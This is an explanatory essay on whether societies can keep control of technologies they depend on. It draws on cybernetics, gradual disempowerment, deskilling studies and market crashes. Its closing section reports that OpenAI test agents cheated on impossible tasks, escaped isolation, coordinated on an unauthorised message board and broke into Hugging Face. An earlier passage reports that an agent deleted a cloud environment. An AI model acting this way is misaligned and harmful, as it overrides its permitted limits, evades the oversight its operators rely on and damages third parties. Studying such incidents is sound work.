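# Whether a society can keep control of a technology it depends on but can no longer follow

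## What does it mean for a society to control a technology?

Modern societies depend on technologies that few of their members could repair, replace or explain, such as power grids, financial markets and nuclear reactors. Artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming another. To control such a technology, people have to decide what they want from it, notice when it goes wrong and be able to change it. People have long asked whether a society can keep doing this once it cannot do without the technology, keep up with it or understand it. In the middle of the twentieth century, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), feared that people would react too slowly to correct a fast machine. AI has made the question urgent because companies and governments now use it to make decisions and take actions.

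Discussions of "losing control" often don't define control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the literature on AI in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, and propose that a person or group is in control if it can set goals that it could plausibly attain, and can then reliably attain them. The goals must take some effort to attain, so someone who sets the goal that the sun should rise tomorrow doesn't control the sunrise. Success through luck doesn't count either, which excludes winning the lottery unless the winner cheated.

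The definition is broader than the usual engineering one, in which control means making some output behave by manipulating an input. The engineering definition suits a petrochemical plant but fits a schoolteacher or a governing party badly, though both can plainly be in control. The broader definition is somewhat vague, since Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. A society might then count as in control simply because it had abandoned every goal that its technology had put out of reach. The definition partly guards against this because goals come in levels. A tourist who misses a flight and books a later one has given up a small goal to keep a higher one, the holiday. A society that gives up its higher goals to accommodate a machine has lost control of those goals, even if it easily attains the rest.

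### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues derive four requirements from the definition. The first is that people can set goals and later reset them. A country may want cheap electricity in one decade and cleaner electricity in the next, and it needs a procedure for changing the goal, which a deadlocked parliament lacks. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops reliability standards for the grid. NERC notes in a filing that all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system must by law follow the standards approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can order NERC to submit a new or modified standard, which gives the government a legal way to reset the goals.

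People also need a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. On a power grid, generation has to match demand moment by moment. A mismatch changes the frequency, the rate at which the alternating current completes its cycle. According to NERC (2019), operators manage frequency mainly by adjusting the output of generators. They read the frequency, decide how much power is missing or in excess, change the output and read the frequency again. The second reading matters as much as the first because it includes the effect of their adjustment.

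A loop can run perfectly and still fail if the available responses are too few or too weak. The third requirement is therefore requisite variety, a concept from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. For example, suppose the weather can be cold, mild or hot and a thermostat has three possible responses. The table gives the state of the room for each combination of weather and response.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
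|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | very cold |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | cold |
| Hot | very hot | hot | comfortable |

A thermostat that can heat, cool or do nothing can keep the room comfortable in any weather. If it can only heat or do nothing, it cannot keep the room comfortable in summer, even with better sensors or a better program for choosing between those two responses.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, proved the general result by treating regulation as a game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To get the same outcome again when the row changes, the regulator must then move to a column it has not yet used, and after a while it runs out of columns. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the number of different outcomes cannot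 fall below *r*/*c*. For the thermostat without cooling that is 3/2, which means at least two outcomes, and one of them is a room at the wrong temperature. If one measures variety in logarithms, the law becomes a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety". He stressed that this law does not depend on experiment, because it describes which arrangements are possible in a table of disturbances and responses. No invention can overturn the law, but an invention can add responses to the table.

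Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that a controller can sometimes manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances, because its surroundings can absorb some disturbances unaided. People often quote the law in a stronger form that ignores this buffering, but the correct inequality subtracts a further constant for it. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment using roughly two actions, which move it about more or less at random. In a well-insulated house, a feeble heater may be enough. Similarly, a society need not match every move of a technology if it can arrange things so that most of those moves do no harm.

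A regulator's variety also depends on how often it can respond. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system that measures the temperature once a year, which would let the room freeze however large its furnace. A regulator is similarly limited by the channel through which it learns what is happening. One of Ashby's exercises describes a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they can deliver 576,000 bits, under 6 per cent of the ten million he would need for complete regulation, however good a general he is. Ashby concluded from the same reasoning that Hitler could regulate Germany with no more than the power of one man, though he added that the future would have to test whether this was true.

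A ruler can get round the limit only by working through other people, who have aims of their own. The fourth requirement is therefore that the goals of the parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole. They need to agree only where one affects the other. A delivery company needs its driver not to steal the parcels, but it doesn't matter to the company whether he is learning the guitar. Parts can also clash when none of them means any harm. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book was listed at more than 23 million dollars, too much for either seller to sell it.

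The third and fourth requirements conflict. Drivers with more discretion can handle more surprises, but they also have more ways to depart from the company's plan. Tight rules keep them to the plan but leave them unable to adapt when a road closes. So a society that wants its institutions or machines to cope with the unexpected has to accept that it won't directly control some of what they do.

### Control of what, and by whom

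Under most definitions of "AI loss of control", people lose control when they can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues instead emphasize control over the things people want from the world, such as a reliable supply of food. People can lose either kind of control and keep the other. For example, courts now receive AI-generated fake evidence that is easy to make and hard to check. The programs that produce it may be doing just what their users asked, so nobody has lost control of a machine, yet the courts may be losing the ability to establish facts. Conversely, a shepherd with a good dog moves the herd where he wants without controlling each sheep. Similarly, a grid operator may not control the solar panels on private roofs but can still hold the frequency steady with the power stations he does control.

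Controlling the machine is therefore one of several means, though often an important one. If the software that runs the power stations starts to do something else, an operator who cannot constrain it will not keep the grid's frequency stable for long.

Whether a technology is under control also depends on whose control is meant. In Ashby's scheme, a controller chooses the target and a regulator, which must obey the controller, keeps the outcome at that target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome. Ashby took the target as given, which is reasonable for an incubator. In a society, however, the people who choose the targets are rarely the people who carry them out, so control can survive at one level while it fails at another. For example, a delivery company loses control of its deliveries when a driver steals the parcels, even though the driver is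 in full control of his truck.

Control of a power grid means something different at each of at least four levels. An operator controls the grid if he can hold its frequency steady. The firm that employs him has goals such as staying solvent, and it can fail at these while the power stays on. A state wants a secure supply at a tolerable price, and it can lose that even when every firm is doing well, for instance if all of them find it profitable to neglect reserves for a rare cold winter. Humanity is the hardest case. Chin and colleagues concede that it has no locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. A gain in control at one level can be a loss at another, as when a government uses AI to watch its citizens more closely. Control can also be lost at every level at once, if many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers and one of them fails.

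### The objection that nobody ever had control

Some writers argue that societies never had control, so they cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues discuss a sophisticated version of this argument by Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociology of Niklas Luhmann. In this view, political systems and public debate reproduce themselves according to their own internal logic. An outsider can disturb such a system but cannot dictate how it responds, so control is a fantasy. Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system works, shaping the conditions around it and intervening in ways it can incorporate.

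Chin and colleagues answer that attunement is control by their definition if it reliably brings about what one wanted. It is indirect control, the kind a company has over its drivers when it sets routes and bonuses. They agree that control is never absolute, since any goal may fail, any loop may break and no regulator can match every possible disturbance. But they argue that without the word "control" we could not distinguish a government that can steer its economy, however roughly, from one that cannot.

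The reply shows that control is possible in principle. In the 1960s the United States set out to put a man on the moon and did so, with up to 400,000 people working on the programme. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because building a machine for one purpose is easier than governing a technology that millions of people use for their own purposes. The definition helps to frame the question of how much control a society has had over a particular technology, but answering it takes evidence. Much of the sceptics' case still holds for humanity as a whole, because without an authority, explicit objectives or a designed loop, it is hard to say what humanity's control consisted of in the first place.

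### Frontier models and agents

AI makes the fourth requirement especially hard to meet because some AI systems pursue goals. Developers build most current systems by machine learning, which means they expose a program to large amounts of data and let it adjust itself instead of writing out the rules. These systems are more versatile than rule-based programs but harder to understand and predict. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser. A developer can turn a frontier model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud-computing business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They treat such agents as able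 to set goals in a functional sense, without taking a position on consciousness, so an agent resembles the delivery company's driver more than its truck.

### How an automated grid could slip out of control

Suppose software, perhaps an AI agent, takes over the grid operator's work. It reads the frequency, decides which power stations should produce more and sends them the commands. The people in the control room supervise it. Four features of such a technology can weaken their control, each mainly affecting a different part of it.

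Operating speed is how fast a technology acts while it is running. It matters relative to people's response time, the time they need to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Ashby's basic scheme assumes that the regulator finishes its work before the outcome begins to take shape, as when a mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. That assumption fails if the software can black out a region in seconds and the engineers need minutes to respond. Even if their alarms are accurate and their decision is correct, the delay impairs their intervention because the grid has already changed by the time the command reaches it.

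Pace of change is how fast new versions of a technology replace old ones. It is independent of how fast the technology operates. A protective relay can cut off a power line in a fraction of a second and stay the same for decades, while a planning program may take all night to produce a schedule and have a new version every month. A high pace of change disrupts the process in which regulators learn how the grid behaves and revise its rules, though it doesn't affect how quickly operators can react. That process is slow even with a familiar technology. NERC's board adopted a revised frequency standard in November 2019 and petitioned FERC the following month, when the standard was still only a proposal. If the supplier replaces the control software while such a proposal is under review, the resulting rule may suit only the old program, which is no longer in use.

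Lack of understanding mainly harms the decision. Ashby and his colleague Roger Conant proved, roughly, that a good regulator must contain, or have access to, a model of the thing it regulates. Suppose the software disconnects a power line on a calm afternoon. The engineers can see this and have time to reverse it, but without a model of how the software works they cannot tell whether it has made a mistake or prevented an accident, so they can only guess whether to reconnect the line. The boundary between sensing and deciding is not sharp, and Chin and colleagues count a faulty picture of the situation as a failure of sensing too.

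A society depends on a technology when stopping it would do more harm than the society is willing or able to bear. Dependence makes requisite variety harder to maintain because it reduces what Chin and colleagues call effective variety, the range of things a controller will actually do. They distinguish this from intrinsic variety, which covers everything the controller could do. Grid engineers, for example, may have a switch that disconnects the software running the grid. If using it would cut the power to hospitals and water pumps, they will leave it alone in all but the worst emergency, so the switch adds little to effective variety. Dependence can also build up across a whole civilisation as people delegate many small tasks for sensible reasons, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Over time, dependence can reduce intrinsic variety as well. Once the engineers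 who used to balance the grid by hand have retired without successors, people can no longer run it that way, even in an emergency.

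## How does a society come to depend on a technology it cannot switch off?

Societies usually come to depend on a technology in small steps, and rarely by deciding to. Suppose a delivery company buys software to plan its drivers' routes. At first the software is only a convenience, because the dispatchers still know the roads and can plan the routes by hand if it fails.

The software saves fuel and wages, so the company lowers its prices. Its competitors then have to buy similar software or lose customers, even if they would rather keep their dispatchers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will create the same pressure, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against firms that give it up. Keeping old equipment can also cause problems. Southwest Airlines cancelled thousands of flights in the 2022 holiday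 season because its technology could not adjust crew schedules properly, according to AP's July 2024 news analysis *Technology's grip on modern life*.

Once the software works well, paying for a second way of doing the same job looks wasteful. The company dismisses most of its dispatchers and stops updating its maps, and the remaining staff get no practice. Customers who still want the old way may have to pay for it. AP notes that some credit card companies charge a fee to send bills by post. Skills can disappear even before a machine can replace them. If people expect a machine to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and young people stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to bring in the machine.

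Finally, other businesses come to rely on the improved service. Supermarkets that receive punctual deliveries close their stockrooms and order each day what they will sell the next. They never bought the routing software and may not know it exists, but their shelves would be empty within days if it stopped. Most of the cost of stopping it now falls on other people and does not appear in the delivery company's accounts.

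### What it costs to stop

A simple model shows how these steps add up. Let V be the value of the service per day, T the number of days people would have to do without it, and f the share of the service that a fallback could carry. A fallback is another way of providing the same service while the technology is stopped. The cost of stopping is then

C = (1 − f) × V × T

Let V be 100 and T be 10. If the dispatchers can still handle 80 per cent of the work, then f is 0.8 and the loss from stopping is 200. If they can handle only 10 per cent, the loss is 900.

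Now suppose people fear that the technology will do 5,000 worth of harm unless they stop it. Stopping is worth it, on average, if the probability of the harm multiplied by 5,000 is greater than C. People with the good fallback should therefore stop once the probability exceeds 4 per cent, and people with the poor one only once it exceeds 18 per cent. If both societies received a credible warning that the probability was 10 per cent, the one with the good fallback would stop and the one with the poor fallback would carry on, even though both face the same danger and agree about its size.

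Dismantling the old way and losing skills both reduce f, while every business that comes to rely on the service raises V. If f is 0.1 and V grows to 600, stopping causes a loss of 5,400, which is more than the harm from the disaster. People would then do better to keep the technology running even if they were certain the disaster would happen. T can also grow, because repairing something takes longer when few people remember how it works.

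The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, stopping prevents all of the harm, and losses mount steadily from day to day. But a hospital with working generators loses little during an hour without mains power, and its losses climb steeply once the fuel runs out. The model also has a single decision-maker, whereas the owner of the routing software will count its own losses and ignore the supermarkets'. Still, it explains why fallbacks tend to deteriorate. Keeping f high costs money every year but helps only in a year when something goes wrong.

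### Collingridge's dilemma

A technology is much easier to stop or change early, before anyone relies on it. David Collingridge explained why people seldom do so in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people cannot know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Later they can see the effects, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In Collingridge's example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, people had built so many other technologies around the car that changing it meant changing them too.

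In the model, C is near zero at first, when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The spread of the technology produces evidence about the harm but also raises C. Whether people act in time depends on whether their estimate of the danger rises faster than the threshold above which stopping is worthwhile.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. This advice gets less attention than the dilemma itself. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with his work.

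Croy objects that if people are as ignorant as Collingridge claims, they cannot follow his advice. Flexibility costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution, or whether the car's eventual problems would be bad enough to justify the expense. But Croy also thinks complete ignorance is uncommon. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the car's. He concludes that while knowledge is scarce, developers should pursue several alternatives and make sure at least some are easy to correct.

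Since 1980, societies have controlled technology better than the dilemma suggests they would. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that experience refutes the dilemma in its extreme form, though the tension between knowledge and control is real. Regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. They could do this because they understood how exhaust gases cause harm, even when the engines were new. Dependence is a much greater obstacle to stopping a technology than to modifying it. The United States could hardly have switched off its coal plants in 2004, but it could change how they ran. The article cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in the country in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had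 tightened.

Regulating a technology late works only if the harm builds slowly and people can reverse it. It also helps to know what is being regulated, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* places AI among the technologies for which this is hardest. The term "AI" covers many different capabilities, whose risks depend on how people use them. A rule aimed at "AI" in general may therefore restrict harmless uses, miss dangerous ones or be easy to evade with a small technical change.

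### How automation wears away skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of lost skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they still expect the operators to take over when the automation fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has watched a plant run itself for years may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and then having to correct that. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something is wrong with the plant. Bainbridge noted that the supervisors of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She also wrote that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

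Bainbridge reasoned from earlier research and industrial experience, while Budzyń and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that experienced doctors did without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). If lost skill explains the whole difference, the doctors became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma without AI within months.

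The study doesn't establish that the system caused the fall, because patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The centres also carried out many more examinations in total after the system arrived, so a heavier workload may account for some of the fall. Nor does the study show whether the doctors would recover their skill if they went back to working alone. But it does make it hard to assume that trained people kept as a fallback will stay as good as they were when the machine arrived.

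### The CrowdStrike outage

Many people around the world discovered that they depended on CrowdStrike, a security company, in July 2024, when it sent out a flawed update that crashed computers running Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. AP reported that Delta Air Lines was among the businesses still recovering days later. In the model, T was the time it took to repair the machines, not the 78 minutes it took to withdraw the update.

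So few machines could do so much damage because airlines, hospitals and other large organisations relied on them, and because these organisations lost their computers at the same time. If one airline's computers fail, it can put its passengers on other airlines, so its f is fairly high, but it loses that fallback if theirs fail the same morning. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity's resilience has historically rested on having many parts that fail for different reasons, and a shared supplier removes some of that protection. People who depend on a supplier may also not know it exists, and so have no reason to arrange a fallback. The forecaster Paul Saffo told AP that people often don't know about such systems until they break.

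The outage is a poor guide to permanent dependence because the affected businesses recovered, and engineers knew what had gone wrong and how to fix it. A long failure with an unknown cause would be a harder test.

### Using AI and depending on it

AI began as a convenience and is quickly becoming routine. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Use has grown considerably since then.

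Figures like these measure use, which affects V, but they don't measure f. A company whose engineers could go back to writing code themselves, only more slowly, depends on AI less than a company that uses it for a single task nobody there can do. Unlike electricity, code keeps working after the tool that produced it has stopped. But the company would lose the ability to change the code safely if its engineers had reviewed it without learning how it worked. To measure dependence, one would have to take the tools away for a week and see what the engineers could still deliver.

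### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions also depend on people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need does more than votes or consumer choice to make institutions serve human interests. If AI takes over the work, institutions could carry on without most people and would have less reason to look after them. This gradual disempowerment could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a machine that plots to seize power.

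The argument starts with the economy. Consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and for more than a century around 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers. People spend their wages on what they want, so firms make what people want. If AI replaces most labour, that link weakens. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable through investments or state benefits but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the harsher one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford some necessities.

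Culture has so far needed people to sustain it and pass it on. Harmful ideologies have often spread, but those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data for later models, and a short prompt can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

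Countries that get most of their revenue from oil, which political scientists call rentier states, need little tax from their citizens and so are under less pressure to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly. It might also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution corrects a failing one, the problem can move elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

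The argument is based on incentives and historical comparisons, and it depends on the strong assumption that AI will become a better substitute for people in nearly all mental work. If people remain necessary for much of that work, they keep much of their influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into the discussion of AI risk, but objects that they treat it as a passive recipient of technology, with feedback that only makes matters worse. Historically, people have noticed what was happening to them and organised against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI often threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to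 organise than the weavers were. The European Union also protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese state controls its economy more tightly, so he thinks a single worldwide slide into losing control is unlikely. The fear of losing control might itself provoke a reaction strong enough to change the course of AI, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker objection to the predicted outcome. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who resist, and they explain how attempts at correction could backfire. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Some of the mechanisms he describes would deepen dependence, because people who earn their living from AI may form a political bloc to defend it, and early technical choices can become hard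 to reverse. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them.

The disagreement is about whether people can still organise effectively once others no longer need their work. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve little. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where AI is heading, the resistance that Jedlička describes has its best chance early on, when the harm is still hard to prove. This is Collingridge's dilemma, except that the obstacle to acting later is a loss of political power rather than expense.

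### Is dependence old, mutual and mostly harmless?

People have worried about serving their machines since at least Samuel Butler in the nineteenth century, yet most have lived longer and more comfortably than their ancestors. Few city dwellers could manage for long without electricity, but hardly anyone thinks their city should never have been wired. Past success shows that a society can depend on a technology and still control it, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could replace the people earlier systems relied on.

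A better reply is that the dependence is mutual, which is largely true of AI at present. The companies that sell it need customers, staff, chips and electricity, so customers and governments have something to withhold. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over tasks does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. But these safeguards depend on one another. A right to decide, like the grid engineers' switch, is of little use if the consequences of using it would be unacceptable. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to erode mutual dependence, so its existence today does not refute them.

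*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few large-scale figures on harm. The researchers used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe form, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even so, at a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 800 million weekly users would have 800,000 such conversations a week if each user held only one conversation.

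In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favourably than the average conversation, so a company that trains its assistant to please users may make such cases more common.

Sharma and colleagues add that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation instead. This is right by their definition, because such people can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. But the definition concerns how people fare while the technology works. A ship's officer who can no longer navigate by the stars loses nothing on an ordinary voyage, and probably steers a better course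 than his predecessors did. He has still lost a fallback, so switching off the satellites for a week would do more harm than it once did, and someone who studied only ordinary voyages would not see the difference.

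## What happens when a technology acts and changes faster than people can respond?

A society with a good fallback can safely stop using a technology, but it still has to notice in time that it should. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained that people might notice too late because machines can act faster than people can assess what they are doing.

### Wiener's argument

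Wiener rejected the view that people will always be able to intervene in what a machine does because they made it. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but nothing guarantees that they will do so in less time than the machine takes to do its work, or even within a generation. Over a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when they can criticise the result but no longer prevent it, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall.

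An off switch does not solve this problem, because people also have to sense what the machine is doing. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. The owners of a fast machine may likewise have a working switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

Whether a technology is too fast for people to respond to depends on how quickly they learn what is happening. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of an automatic bottle factory sets it to produce as much as possible. The machines are not especially quick, and anyone could turn them off, but the owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

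Wiener's evidence in 1960 was slight. He pointed to checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them, sometimes with unexpected tactics, but losing at checkers does no harm. Many fast machines are safe. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second, long before a driver could react, and nobody considers this a loss of control. Engineers worked out how airbags would behave and tested them in crashes before selling any. Wiener's argument therefore applies to machines that can do serious harm before people can respond and whose behaviour nobody has worked out beforehand. He added that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

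### How much harm a late stop allows

If a machine does harm at a steady rate, the total before it stops is

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in US shares, made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers. An obsolete function on that server started up again and kept sending orders because it did not register that the customers' orders were already filled. Knight announced a loss of about $440 million, which the SEC later put at more than $460 million.

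By its own figure, Knight lost almost $10 million a minute. If its staff had stopped the server after five minutes, the loss would have been about $49 million. A limit on orders that cut the rate of loss by nine-tenths would have kept the loss to about $44 million, even if staff had still taken 45 minutes to respond. These figures are rough because they assume a steady rate of loss, and Knight lost much of the money when it had to get rid of the shares.

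Knight's staff could have detected the fault before any harm began. The SEC found that the firm's computers had sent them 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. Once trading started, the engineers wrongly suspected the new software and quickly removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to make the same mistake as the eighth, so the harm grew faster.

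### Why a late correction has to be gentle

A correction can also make things worse when the diagnosis was right but is now out of date. For example, if the water in an unfamiliar shower is cold, you turn the tap towards hot. Nothing happens for a few seconds, so you turn it further. Then the water scalds you, and you turn the tap too far back.

Control theory gives an exact limit for a simple case. Let *x* be the deviation from the target, such as the number of degrees by which the water is too warm. The controller pushes back with strength *K* against the deviation as it was a time τ ago:

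dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

The deviation dies away only if K × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, it swings back and forth forever because the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. The controller pushes hardest when the deviation is already back at zero, which sends it off in the other direction. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the one before.

Suppose the delay is ten minutes. Then K must be less than 0.157 per minute, so the controller can correct the deviation at no more than about 16 per cent per minute. At 10 per cent the swings die away, and at 20 per cent they grow. With a delay of one minute, the limit would be ten times as high. A longer delay therefore requires weaker corrections, which may be too weak to deal with a large disturbance.

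The situation is worse if the deviation grows by itself, as a fire does. If it doubles every ten minutes when left alone, no correction of this kind, however strong, can contain it once the delay exceeds about 14 minutes (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A controller can tolerate a longer delay if it predicts the deviation instead of reacting to old measurements, but this requires a good model of the process.

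Nobody can measure K for a parliament, so these limits cannot be calculated for politics. But governments face the same choice between reacting strongly and waiting for better information. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC issued an overnight emergency order that banned investors from betting against the shares of financial companies. A few months later its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that the costs appeared to outweigh the benefits and that, knowing what it knew by then, the commission would not do it again.

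### Markets that move faster than people

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, traced the crash to a program that a large investor started at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price.

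High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This pushed up the volume, so the investor's program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep what it was selling. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped futures trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Trading in individual shares remained chaotic, with some selling for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

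The two agencies published their findings almost five months after the crash, and their explanation was incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. This fits Wiener's argument well, since people understood the crash only long after it was over.

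Most events of this kind are much smaller and shorter. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011. It counted a crash if the price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within a second and a half, and a spike if the price rose in the same way. These events became far more common at durations below about one second, which the researchers interpreted as the point where people stop taking part and trading programs react only to one another.

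Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed most of these events on a type of order, allowed by US market rules, that can use up all the offers on one exchange without being routed to better prices elsewhere. Braun and colleagues (2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events they studied. If so, an oversized order in a thin market can explain the typical event without a chain reaction among machines. Whatever the cause, nobody could have intervened during these events, and people could only change the rules between them.

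### The attack on Hugging Face

Unlike trading programs, which mostly follow rules that someone wrote, an AI agent works out its own steps, so its supervisors may not know what kind of trouble to look for. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could break into practice software. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, escaped from the isolated computers they were running on and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

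OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. The table combines the investigation's findings with times from OpenAI's technical report and times that Hugging Face published.

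| Date and time (UTC), 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get round a block and reach the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, rebuilds a server that agents have taken over and resumes testing |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server |
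| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
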